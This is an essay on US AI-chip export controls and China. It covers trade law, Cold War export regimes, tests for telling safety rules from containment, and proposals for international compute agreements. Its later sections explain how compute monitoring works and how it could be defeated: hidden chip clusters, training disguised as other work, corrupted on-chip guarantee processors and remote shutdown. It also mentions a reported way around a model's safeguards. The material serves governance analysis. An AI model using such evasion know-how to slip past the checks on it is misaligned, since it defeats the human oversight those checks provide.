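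If a panel did hear the case, Jaffe thinks the United States would find it hardest to prove an emergency. The talks and trade truce of 2026 would make that harder. He sees a better chance in the clause on goods that supply a military establishment, since reporters have found Chinese military bodies buying Nvidia chips despite the controls. He draws on a test by the legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda, based on how likely the goods are to reach an army, how militarily sensitive they are, and whether there is military tension between the countries.

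Liu and Lee (2026) disagree in *Strategic Stalemates*, arguing that security interests should be read narrowly, so that the exception does not cover commercial or dual-use chips and AI models.

The outcome would largely depend on the word "indirectly". If it covers any chip that might end up in military hands, Jaffe's argument holds for nearly every Chinese buyer. If it covers only sales intended to supply an army, the argument holds for a laboratory with defence contracts but hardly for an online shop. The narrower reading would give the military rationale a limit, which BIS's own reasoning about China's chip industry lacked.

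China has had several reasons not to press for a ruling. Washington could appeal a defeat and leave the dispute unresolved, while a victory for Washington would legally endorse the controls. A narrow reading of Article XXI could also endanger China's own restrictions on critical minerals. China's failure to request a panel therefore does not indicate that it doubts its accusation.

### Would the controls pass as a safety measure?

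The United States has not defended the controls under Article XX(b), but it could argue that they protect human life from accidents and misuse involving advanced AI.

A panel would first ask whether the danger is real. Scientific disagreement would not defeat the American case, because the Appellate Body held in 2001, when it upheld France's ban on asbestos, that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority opinion. The panel would also check whether the text and design of the controls address the danger. Misuse would probably pass this step, because BIS has cited it, but loss of control would look like an afterthought.

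The panel would next ask whether the controls are necessary, weighing how much they reduce the danger against how much they restrict trade. The American case has two weaknesses on this test. Ansari observes that the controls depend on checking how buyers use chips and on detecting diversion, but do not themselves make either possible. Steinfeld, in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, argues that they push Chinese companies to develop technology in directions the United States may not be able to control. Still, a panel would not demand certainty, and saving lives is the most important interest a government can invoke.

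China could then propose a milder measure that would protect people equally well. It might suggest selling chips only to laboratories that pass independent safety tests, or renting them out in data centres where the owner can watch for dangerous uses. The United States could reasonably answer that it cannot take chips back from a laboratory in China that breaks its promises. That answer is weaker for rented chips, because the owner can cut off the customer.

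Equal treatment would be the hardest requirement for the United States to meet, as a 2007 case against Brazil shows. Brazil had banned imports of retreaded tyres because discarded tyres collect water in which disease-carrying mosquitoes breed. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect health, but Brazil lost because it had exempted its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc for reasons unrelated to health.

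The chip controls also make distinctions that have little to do with AI safety. A careful laboratory in China faces restrictions that a careless one in a friendly country does not, and no comparable limit applies to American laboratories. The weaker safeguards of Chinese models are a relevant difference that the United States could cite, but the controls do not depend on it, because a Chinese company cannot escape them by improving its safeguards.

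Some conditions on H200 sales would also look like a disguised restriction, because they protect American customers' supply of chips. China lost a similar case in 2014, after the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged its limits on rare earth exports. China had said it was conserving resources and reducing pollution, but the panel found that its export quotas helped secure materials for Chinese manufacturers.

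A government can repair a measure that fails in this way. In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles as the United States required. It accepted the aim, but found that the United States had negotiated seriously with some countries but not others, and had insisted on its own methods. The United States then offered talks to the countries it had neglected and began accepting other methods that were equally effective. Malaysia challenged the ban again and lost in 2001. The case fell under a different paragraph of Article XX, but the same opening clause applied.

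The equivalent for chips would be for the United States to negotiate safety conditions with China and supply any laboratory that met them. It could then no longer use the controls to stay as far ahead as possible.

### COCOM and the Soviet bloc

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) is the closest precedent for the chip controls. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc and China. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a comparison of COCOM with the present controls, dates the committee's creation to 1949, the year of Czechoslovakia's complaint. Members kept the committee informal partly because some governments wanted to play down the discrimination, but everyone knew which countries it targeted.

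COCOM's choice of which countries to deny matched its stated purpose more closely than its choice of goods did. Members meant to leave ordinary trade alone, but American officials pressed for wider controls after the Korean War began and again after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. In 1976 an influential report for the US Defense Department recommended controlling manufacturing know-how instead of finished products. It even argued that civilian computers would improve the Soviet Union's "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology.

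Czechoslovakia had predicted this expansion in 1949. Jaffe quotes its warning that "practically everything" might count as war potential, which would extend controls far into peacetime industry. Eastern bloc governments therefore complained of discrimination, and the Soviet Union obtained what it could through smuggling, spying and third countries.

These relationships did eventually change, mostly because the excluded states changed their conduct. After the revolutions of 1989, COCOM relaxed its controls for Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia in return for safeguards against re-export. It had already eased controls on China in the 1980s, when Western governments saw the country as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Access therefore depended on political alignment, as COCOM's purpose implied, and a state could not gain it by meeting a technical standard alone.

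### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's purpose could in principle apply equally to every country. Its founders began meeting after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. They agreed on export conditions to stop civilian trade from contributing to weapons. From 1992 the group generally required any buyer not recognized as a nuclear-weapon state to accept international inspection of all its nuclear facilities.

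In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its export rules, although India had nuclear weapons, had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its military facilities closed to inspectors. The United States lobbied for the exemption, arguing that India had a good record of not spreading nuclear technology. India promised to open its civilian reactors to inspection and continue its moratorium on tests. But the Bush administration also wanted India as a partner in balancing China.

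India and Pakistan drew opposite conclusions from the exemption. In 1998 the Indian politician Jaswant Singh had called the global nuclear order "nuclear apartheid", but after the exemption India adopted the group's export rules and in 2016 applied to join. Pakistan, which also had nuclear weapons outside the treaty, did not get the same terms. Its officials called the exemption discriminatory and asked for criteria that any non-member could meet.

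Pakistan's worse record explains part of the difference, since the network of its scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But the group made an exception for one named country, much as Brazil had done for its trading partners. It could have answered the charge of favouritism by publishing conditions that excluded Pakistan because of its record and set out how it could qualify.

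### Wassenaar's promise to target nobody

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM in 1996 and covers conventional weapons and dual-use technology. Its members declared in the founding text that the arrangement would not be directed against any state or group of states and would not impede genuine civil transactions. Russia and several other former COCOM targets were among the founders. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, most members implicitly had countries such as Iran and North Korea in mind.

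The Wassenaar Arrangement's declaration that it is not directed against any state is hard to test because the group itself does not refuse exports. Its 42 members agree on a list of sensitive goods, but each government decides which exports to refuse. A member can therefore use the common list to restrict China while the group remains neutral. Russia's membership has also made the list harder to update, and the United States now builds its chip controls through smaller groups of allies.

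China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and its state media have often described the group as a Western tool for keeping advanced chipmaking equipment out of China. The members' promise not to target any country did not persuade the state media, since Chinese companies still could not buy the machines. But China has not rejected every export-control group. It criticized supplier groups as discriminatory in the 1990s, then joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and later opposed India's application, arguing that new members should have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

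Beijing also relies on multilateral standards in its complaint over chips, comparing the roughly 2,800 items on the American control list with about 1,800 under international agreements, including those on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The comparison helps China's case, because a shorter list would restrict it less. But it also commits Beijing to accepting that some export controls are legitimate if enough countries have agreed on them.

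## Which observable features would separate a safety regime from containment?

When the state whose AI seems dangerous is also the main rival, concern for safety and a wish for containment can lead to the same act. Two US officials might review an application to send chips to a Chinese laboratory, one fearing only that the laboratory will lose control of a model and the other wanting only to keep China behind. Both would refuse the licence, so an outsider could not tell from the refusal which official decided. As the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule implies, an act that is likely under both motives is poor evidence for either.

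The two officials would disagree about other applications. The one who fears accidents would refuse chips to a careless laboratory in France, might approve a careful one in China, and would want American laboratories to meet the same standard. The other official would have no reason to do any of this. Outsiders can therefore learn most from the policy features on which the two would disagree.

Americans have the same difficulty judging China's motives. Goldstein writes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that China has expressed some interest in safeguards, but "largely to dull the U.S. edge". A slowdown would help China catch up whether or not Beijing feared the technology, so a Chinese proposal for one would not show whether it did.

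Seven features can help: the rule's target, symmetry, scope, consistency, exit, independent checking, and a say in the rules for those it restricts.

### Target and the swap test

A safety rule should target dangerous conduct or capabilities, such as training a very large model without testing it, while a containment rule has to single out the rival in some way. The European Union's AI Act applies regardless of a developer's nationality, but the US chip controls take nationality into account.

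Supporters of the controls can reply that a government's record is a safety risk. Even if a laboratory is careful, its government could seize the model, order the staff to remove the safeguards or keep inspectors out. This is a good reason for a rule to take governments into account, but instead of naming particular governments, the rule could list disqualifying conduct, such as refusing inspections, and apply the list to friendly governments too.

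A neutrally worded rule can still be aimed at one country. In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission moved to keep new foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots off the American market. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM (2026), replied that the measure was non-discriminatory on the surface but discriminated against Chinese companies in substance. However, an unequal burden does not prove bad faith, since a fair rule against careless laboratories would fall hardest on the country that had the most of them.

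A swap test looks past the wording. Let D(n, r) be the decision on an applicant from country n whose AI work poses a risk r, including any risk from the applicant's government. Keep r the same and replace the rival with an ally. Under a pure safety rule,

D(rival, r) = D(ally, r)

for every level of risk. If an ally with the same safety record would get the chips and the rival would not, nationality mattered for some reason other than risk. A government can escape this conclusion by insisting that the rival's r is always higher. It should then be able to say what the rival could do to lower it.

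### Symmetry

One such feature is symmetry, meaning that the controlling state accepts the limits it imposes on others. Containment works only if the limits are unequal. Goldstein quotes a June 2026 report in which Anthropic wrote that a meaningful slowdown would require leading laboratories in several countries "agreeing to stop under the same conditions" and being able to verify that the others had stopped.

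Some safety advocates would object that equal limits remove the lead that lets a careful country slow down. States can also consent to unequal rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes only five states as nuclear powers, yet nearly every other state has joined it.

A leading state could partly answer this objection by accepting equal duties while keeping its larger stock of chips. For example, it could submit its own large training runs to the tests it demands abroad. The United States has taken a step in this direction. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 created a standing process for government review of frontier models before release. But this review is separate from the chip controls, and a Chinese laboratory cannot obtain chips by passing an equivalent one.

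### Scope

A safety regime should restrict only the compute relevant to the stated risk, whereas officials who want containment gain from restricting almost anything useful to the rival. Because AI chips are general-purpose and a buyer can spread a large project over several sites, any workable rule will also restrict some harmless uses. The number of harmless uses it restricts is therefore more informative than whether it restricts any.

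The remote access rule of November 2026 shows how to check. Its threshold of 12,000,000 TPP for each data centre is about 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations per second at peak. Suppose that a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 operations, the level at which President Biden's diffusion framework would have controlled the weights of closed models. If training achieves 40% of the peak rate, it will take

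10^26 / (0.4 × 7.5 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds

or more than ten years. To finish in three months, the developer would need about 40 such data centres. This threshold looks low for a rule aimed at frontier training, even allowing for companies that combine sites. But BIS cited cyber-attacks and disinformation, for which an attacker only has to run a model, and 760 H200s can run many copies of one. The threshold is therefore easier to defend for the dangers BIS named than for loss of control.

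It also matters whether a threshold is fixed or moves with the frontier. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if ten better models exist. A threshold that rises as the leader improves will protect the leader's relative position. A moving threshold can still serve safety in cybersecurity, because defenders may use newer models to fix weaknesses an older model can find.

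### Consistency

In a safety regime, licensing decisions should depend on risk, so an outsider can look for decisions that changed when the risk had not. The 25% payment attached to H200 sales is suspicious because it does nothing to make the chips safer.

Favouring allies is harder to judge. An ally that shares intelligence and prosecutes smugglers makes diversion less likely, so a licensing office concerned only with risk might treat it better. But that office should also withdraw that treatment from an ally that neglects enforcement. Officials change their minds and administrations change, so one inconsistent decision shows little. An observer may need years of licensing decisions to see a clear pattern.

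### Exit

A safety regime could publish conditions that a restricted state can meet to regain access to chips. A state that wants containment cannot safely make this offer, because its rival might meet the conditions and get the chips. The offer is evidence of a safety regime only if a country could meet the conditions while remaining powerful. Requiring it to abandon its chip industry, for example, would itself be a form of containment.

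A laboratory might behave well only until the chips arrive, but a supplier could reduce this risk by renting out computing power first and selling chips later, in small numbers. Companies might also do only enough to meet the published conditions, as Nvidia did when it designed chips just below the 2022 limits. This matters less if the conditions concern safety, because a laboratory that does the minimum to meet a good safety standard is still safer than it was before.

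### Independent checking and a say in the rules

Someone outside the government that imposes the controls should be able to confirm both that the danger is real and that a restricted state has met the conditions. Governments will object that their evidence is secret or that publishing it would help attackers, but they could still show it to a few cleared experts from several countries.

A country does not need to lead in AI to test models. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an article by 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster, argues that testing a model costs far less than training one, so many research institutes and governments could do it.

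A joint British and American assessment in July 2026 supports this. As Woodward and Rogoyski describe it, the testers gave AI models 41 recent vulnerabilities in software used by web browsers. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code. The most capable closed models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41. A licensing officer who looked only at capability would have restricted the closed models first. However, the testers had switched off safeguards on the American models, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An estimate of risk should include both capability and safeguards. Beijing might also want a tester from outside the US alliance system.

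Restricted states have a say in the rules if they can comment on proposals, suggest changes and appeal decisions. Giving them a hearing without a veto would address the usual objection, that a dangerous state would use its position to obstruct. The greater weakness of this test is that a government can easily collect comments and ignore them.

### The June 2026 model licences

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the requirement covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the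 licence requirement the first known US use of export control powers of this kind.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says the order followed a hurried 24 hours. Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Anthropic indicated that the concern involved cybersecurity tasks such as finding weaknesses in software. It described the problem as narrow and said Lutnick's letter gave no specific details.

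On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos. It lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

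The order fits a safety motive better than containment of China. It applied to a French bank as much as to a Chinese one, and it ended once the company had responded to the reported weakness. The order did not restrict Americans, though in practice they lost access to the models too. An American could have misused the same flaw, but export law could not have reached Americans, so leaving them out is weak evidence against a safety motive.

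The June order may have had motives other than safety and containment. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably suspect that personal animosity played a part in the order, although his argument does not depend on it. He says the government had no trusted process for checking the claim about the safeguards. He proposes a review agency, established by law, that would treat all leading American developers alike and work towards mutual recognition with allies.

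Treating allies and rivals alike did not reassure the allies. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. They compare the episode with satellite navigation, where the US ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis helped persuade Europe to build its own system, Galileo. The Commerce Department had published no criteria for the June order, so a friendly government could not tell when it might lose access again.

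### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export restrictions, banning exports of 14 and requiring licences for 26. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The public had until 15 November to comment, but exporters had to start registering some transfers immediately, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

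China's commerce ministry explained the revision of its catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a Q&A carried by the state broadcaster. It said the revision was routine and did not target any country. It warned that AI able to write and alter malicious code could endanger everyone if non-state actors obtained it, and it wanted AI to remain under human control at all times. The ministry thus connected its export controls to loss of control over AI, which BIS had not done in explaining its chip rules.

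The draft defines much of what it covers by capability. According to 荣 (2026), *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the core technology of a large model needs a licence if it involves at least 10^26 operations or two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), or if the model ranks among the world's top ten. Similar thresholds apply to AI agents, such as the ability to coordinate at least 60 at once. Other conditions depend on data or use, including a ban on exporting models trained on what China classes as core national data.

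How foreigners get access to the technology also matters. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could still use restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but installing the models on servers abroad would fall under the controls. This distinction makes sense for safety because an owner who hosts the model can cut off a customer, as with rented chips.

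The lenient treatment of open models makes much less sense for preventing misuse, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. The new rules would exempt technology that is already public, and companies could get automatic licences to release more. 荣 notes that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which both exceed two trillion parameters, are largely exempt because they are open, while Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 is not. Beijing's inability to recall published models could explain their exemption, but not the easy approval of future releases. The American diffusion framework likewise controlled only closed models.

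Parts of the draft look more like industrial protection. The top-ten condition depends on a model's rank, so a model could stop meeting it just because competitors improved. The ministry also promised to remove technologies from the list once they were no longer advanced. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan said the list protected China's economic and technological interests and would stop others from "cherry-picking" the country's most advanced technologies.

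荣 traces the policy partly to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta for $2–2.5 billion. The Chinese government blocked the sale in April 2026. The state-affiliated account 玉渊谭天 says that China's objective criteria contrast with an American habit of sorting countries into blocs. But it also expresses hope that the new system will give China more influence over international rules.

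China's reasons are mixed too. The draft would not limit the same capabilities inside China, and it promises easier terms for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. In June, MOFCOM (2026) gave both non-proliferation and retaliation as reasons for restricting exports to ten American entities.

### The results compared

| Test | US chip controls | June 2026 model licences | China's October 2026 draft |
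|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Chip performance, then destination and headquarters | Two models, but all foreigners | Mostly capability, data and use |
| Symmetry | No equivalent limits on US laboratories | None in the order, though Americans also lost access | No equivalent limits inside China |
| Scope | Broad, with some exemptions | Narrow in models, but covered every use | Mixed: malicious code, but also solar power |
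| Consistency | Weak: payments and trade talks affected decisions | Unclear: one company, already in a dispute with the government | Too early to judge |
| Exit | No safety conditions that would earn the newest chips | Yes, but by private negotiation | Licences for 26 technologies, none for the other 14 |
| Independent checking | Of chip specifications, not of the danger | None published | No outside check of the danger announced |
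| A say in the rules | Some public comment, no role for China | None | Public comment, and consultation with Chinese companies |
| Swap test | Fails | Passes between foreign countries, fails between foreigners and Americans | Mostly passes, except for favoured members |

Adding up the results would be misleading, because a policy can be free of containment and still be protectionist or arbitrary. China's draft does well on the target criterion partly because a government protecting its technology from every foreign buyer need not name a rival. The June order passes much of the swap test, yet it frightened allies.

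### Which tests carry most weight?

The most important features are safety conditions for lifting the controls and equal safety duties for American laboratories. If Washington published such conditions and Chinese laboratories met them, it would have to let them buy the chips or openly break its own rule. If American laboratories had equal duties, they would bear some of the burden too. A government that wanted only to hold China back would avoid both commitments. The present chip controls do badly on both, so their design fits containment, or the pursuit of a lead, better than a safety regime. Their supporters may still be sincerely concerned about safety.

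The swap test is a good way to expose a double standard, but it depends on a fair estimate of risk. Independent checking is therefore important, even though it reveals little about motive by itself. Neutral wording and consultation deserve the least weight because a government can offer both while giving up almost nothing.

Even a policy that passed every test would not prove a pure motive. A government might accept fair rules to please its allies, or because it expected the rival to fail them. But the rules can make the motive matter less. Let m be the probability that the controlling government sincerely cares about safety, and let k be the probability that an insincere one would keep to its published conditions anyway, because breaking them would be too costly. If a sincere government always keeps its word, a restricted state that meets the conditions can expect to get access with probability

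m + (1 − m)k

These figures are illustrative. If k is 0.1, a state that puts m at 30% estimates its chance of access at 37%, and one that puts m at 5% estimates it at about 15%. If k is 0.8, the estimates are 86% and 81%. The two states still disagree about the controlling government's motive, but at the higher k they have nearly the same reason to meet the conditions.

The value of k rises when the conditions are hard to abandon, for example because they are set by a law that officials cannot waive or because an outside body confirms when a state has qualified. The Commerce Department imposed the June licence requirement by letter and withdrew it the same way 18 days later, so foreign buyers now have little reason to think k is high.

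## Could a compute agreement win acceptance from the states it restricts?

Countries such as Malaysia, which mainly want clear conditions for buying chips, could probably accept a compute agreement. China would be much harder to win over. Most proposals either exclude it or preserve the American advantage in chips. The devices that would let each side check the other also resemble the remote-control features that Beijing already suspects are in Nvidia's products. An agreement that solved both problems would require the United States to give up much of its lead, which it has not offered to do.

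### The main proposals

The Secure Chips Agreement would keep the export controls but give restricted states a way to qualify for chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The agency would certify whether a country regulates its most advanced AI properly, and members would sell leading chips only to certified countries. If a country later broke the rules, members could refuse to sell it the next generation of chips. They would not need to take back the chips it already had, because those would soon be out of date.

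In principle, this would give China a way to have the restrictions lifted, which the present controls lack. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, China has the world's most extensive AI regulations, including compulsory registration and testing of models. It might therefore meet some of the conditions sooner than the United States, where Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. But Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies without China, so China would have to seek certification from those allies. Belfield expects China to be absent partly because of fears of Chinese spying and partly because China objects to the export controls.

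Belfield also expects states to object to a compute agreement as many do to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, saying that it unfairly divides countries into those that may have a technology and those that may not. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent having to qualify. But Malaysia's main complaint in November 2026 was about unclear rules, and published conditions would answer it.

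In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that member states regulate frontier AI at home and deny chips and cloud computing to countries that stay out. Besides the right to buy chips, members that would otherwise gain little from AI would receive a share of its benefits from the richest members, through subsidized models, reserved computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to help decide what they get, but worries that a state might take the shared chips or models and then leave. Benefits that a donor can withdraw are therefore the safest for it to offer, but they also leave the recipient most dependent.

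O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join, and recommends sharing benefits partly as an alternative to Chinese development programmes. A reader in Beijing would see that the plan was partly strategic from the start.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, has drafted a treaty that would bind both the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. The ban is strict, since training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many operations. The two countries would be the first members of the governing council, and countries outside the agreement would face export controls. The halt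 could last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that the halt would give up the American lead and that the political will does not yet exist. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium.

A simpler plan would limit how many gigawatts of new data centres the United States and China may build. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* argues that even this coarse limit would cause a significant delay, because the next stage of AI development depends on adding huge amounts of computing capacity. Other countries could build more to serve their own populations.

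| Proposal | Whom it binds | What it limits | Who checks | What a restricted state gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | Member states | Chip sales to states without certified safety rules | An international AI agency | The right to buy chips once certified |
| Chips for Peace | Members, led by the US and its democratic allies | Dangerous frontier AI, and exports to non-members | International experts and other members | Chips and a share of AI's benefits |
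| Treaty to halt superintelligence | The US, China and as many others as possible | Large training runs and some AI research | A technical body, with independent US and Chinese checks | The same limits on the US, and for China a seat on the council |
| Limit on data centres | The US and China first | Gigawatts of new capacity | Inspectors, as in the nuclear regime | A slower race, and for other countries more room to build |

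All four would place some duty on American laboratories, which the present chip controls do not.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle the chip trade to secure a deal under which both countries slow down.

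### How a rival could check

Inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. Belfield would give every leading chip a unique identity and record each transfer in a registry, from the factory until the chip is destroyed. The registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be responsible, so each company would have a reason to check its customers.

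A registry of new sales would miss the chips that people already own. Scher and colleagues expect each government to suspect the other of hiding some, so intelligence and police agencies would search for hidden chips through supply records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Under the treaty, any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored building.

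A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. At 40% of their peak rate, 16 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second. A hidden cluster of that size would pass the approval threshold of 10^22 operations in 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the banned level of 10^24. Better algorithms would shorten that time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year, so after two years the hidden cluster could train an equally capable model in under seven months. The treaty therefore also restricts some AI research. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and governments would interview them to check that they had stopped doing it.

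Inspectors would then visit the declared data centres, compare the machines with the registry and look for tampering. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors working alongside staff and questioning them, as they do at banks and nuclear power plants. A very large undeclared site would be hard to hide, because satellites can detect the building and its heat.

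Counting chips does not show what they are used for. Ansari rates billing records and power readings as usable now, and reports that software can recognize AI training from such data with 95% accuracy. That result comes from cooperative operators. Nobody has systematically tested the software on operators who disguise training as other work, as a government breaking a treaty would.

Hardware-enabled guarantees would provide stronger evidence. Aarne and Petrie (2025, *Part III*) explore a design in which a second processor monitors the AI chip from inside the same tamper-resistant enclosure. This "guarantee processor" could count the operations in a training run and sign the total with a secret key. A rival could then trust the number without seeing the model or the data. The processor could also stop the chip when a run passed an agreed limit.

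Governments might try to corrupt the guarantee processors during manufacture, so Aarne and Petrie want representatives of each bloc in the factories and separate organisations testing the products. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of finished devices in great detail. If they sample a share p, the chance that they catch at least one of n corrupted devices is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Sampling one in 1,000 devices gives a 63% chance of exposing a batch of 1,000 corrupted devices, a 95% chance for a batch of 3,000, and only a 1% chance for a batch of ten. Sampling would therefore be quite good at exposing a secret training project, which needs thousands of chips, but almost useless against the theft of a powerful model, for which Aarne and Petrie think one corrupted device may be enough.

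Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely. A programme that started now would finish in 2032 at the earliest. Until then, each government's inspectors would need regular physical access to the other's data centres, which neither government has offered.

### Why the devices alarm Beijing

China has already objected to much simpler technology. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, hidden functions that would let an outsider spy on the chip or control it. The US government had said two weeks earlier that it would allow H20 sales again. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, and American experts who had said that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature.

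Those calls were real. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have location verification before they are exported. The administration's AI Action Plan, published eight days before the summons, also recommended exploring location verification.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and the Chinese regulator published no technical evidence that they did. Beijing also had a commercial reason to cast doubt on the H20, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy from Huawei. By September the regulator had again told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. China may therefore have mixed reasons for rejecting American chips, as Washington does for withholding them.

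Location verification itself is fairly harmless, because it need not reveal anything about the owner's work. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, so a chip in Shanghai could not be passed off as one in Frankfurt.

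But American proposals often go further. Belfield lists both location checks and remote enforcement, in which a chip slows down or stops unless an outside party regularly renews its certificate. Belfield wants governments to be able to disable smuggled chips this way. A Chinese bank running on such chips would have good reason to see remote enforcement as a way for a foreign government to shut down its systems.

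### What open design and joint manufacture would cure

Publishing the design would make hidden functions easier to find. Aarne and Petrie point to existing open projects, such as OpenTitan, that could supply parts of the guarantee processor. They warn that subtle weaknesses can go unnoticed even in a published design, and cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. It would be much harder for either side to plant such a weakness if Chinese and American engineers designed the device together and had to justify every choice. The physical enclosure most needs joint design, because engineers have fewer ways to prove that a casing resists tampering than that software is correct.

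Even a perfect design does not guarantee that the factory followed it. If the two blocs could not agree on joint oversight of production, each could make its own guarantee processor. Every chip would carry both and lock itself if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the overhead from, say, 5% to 10%. The part that compares the outputs would still need a casing that both sides trust, perhaps several nested casings from different blocs.

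Using two processors, one from each bloc, prevents either bloc from secretly approving its own violations. But a bloc that could make its processor give a wrong answer on command could still commit sabotage by locking the other bloc's chips.

Neither remedy helps with an off switch that everyone knows about. If only Washington can renew the certificates, China would still depend on Washington even if Chinese engineers could inspect every transistor. One solution is to require both governments' consent before anyone changes the rules or disables a chip, though either could then block an urgent change. Another is to have the chips report violations but not block them. A violator could then keep training until other governments responded, but nobody could disable the chips that another country's banks use.

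### The frozen lead

Even with perfect verification, equal limits can have unequal effects. Suppose the United States has 60 units of compute and China has 10. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* starts its scenario of tighter controls with the same sixfold gap. The other figures in the table are illustrative.

| Rule | United States after five years | China after five years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
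| Equal cap: each adds two units a year | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| Same cap, but China can obtain only one unit a year | 70 | 15 | 55 |
| Common ceiling of 60, with China adding ten units a year | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Equal cap, with 25 American units reserved for Chinese users | 45 to use | 45 to use | 0 |

Under the equal cap, China is still 50 units behind after five years, though the ratio between the two countries' compute falls from 6 to 3.5. The lower ratio would help China train competitive models, because improvements in AI tend to follow multiples of compute. But a government worried about how many AI agents its rival could run would focus on the 50-unit gap. A cap on percentage growth would be worse for China. If both countries' compute grew by 10% a year, they would end with 96.6 and 16.1 units, and the gap would widen to 80.5.

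China benefits from its allowance only if it can get the chips. In the second row, American export controls stay in force and Chinese factories can supply only half of what the agreement permits. Setting the same cap for both countries then increases the American lead. Amodei's plan to pace AI jointly with China while keeping the controls could have this effect.

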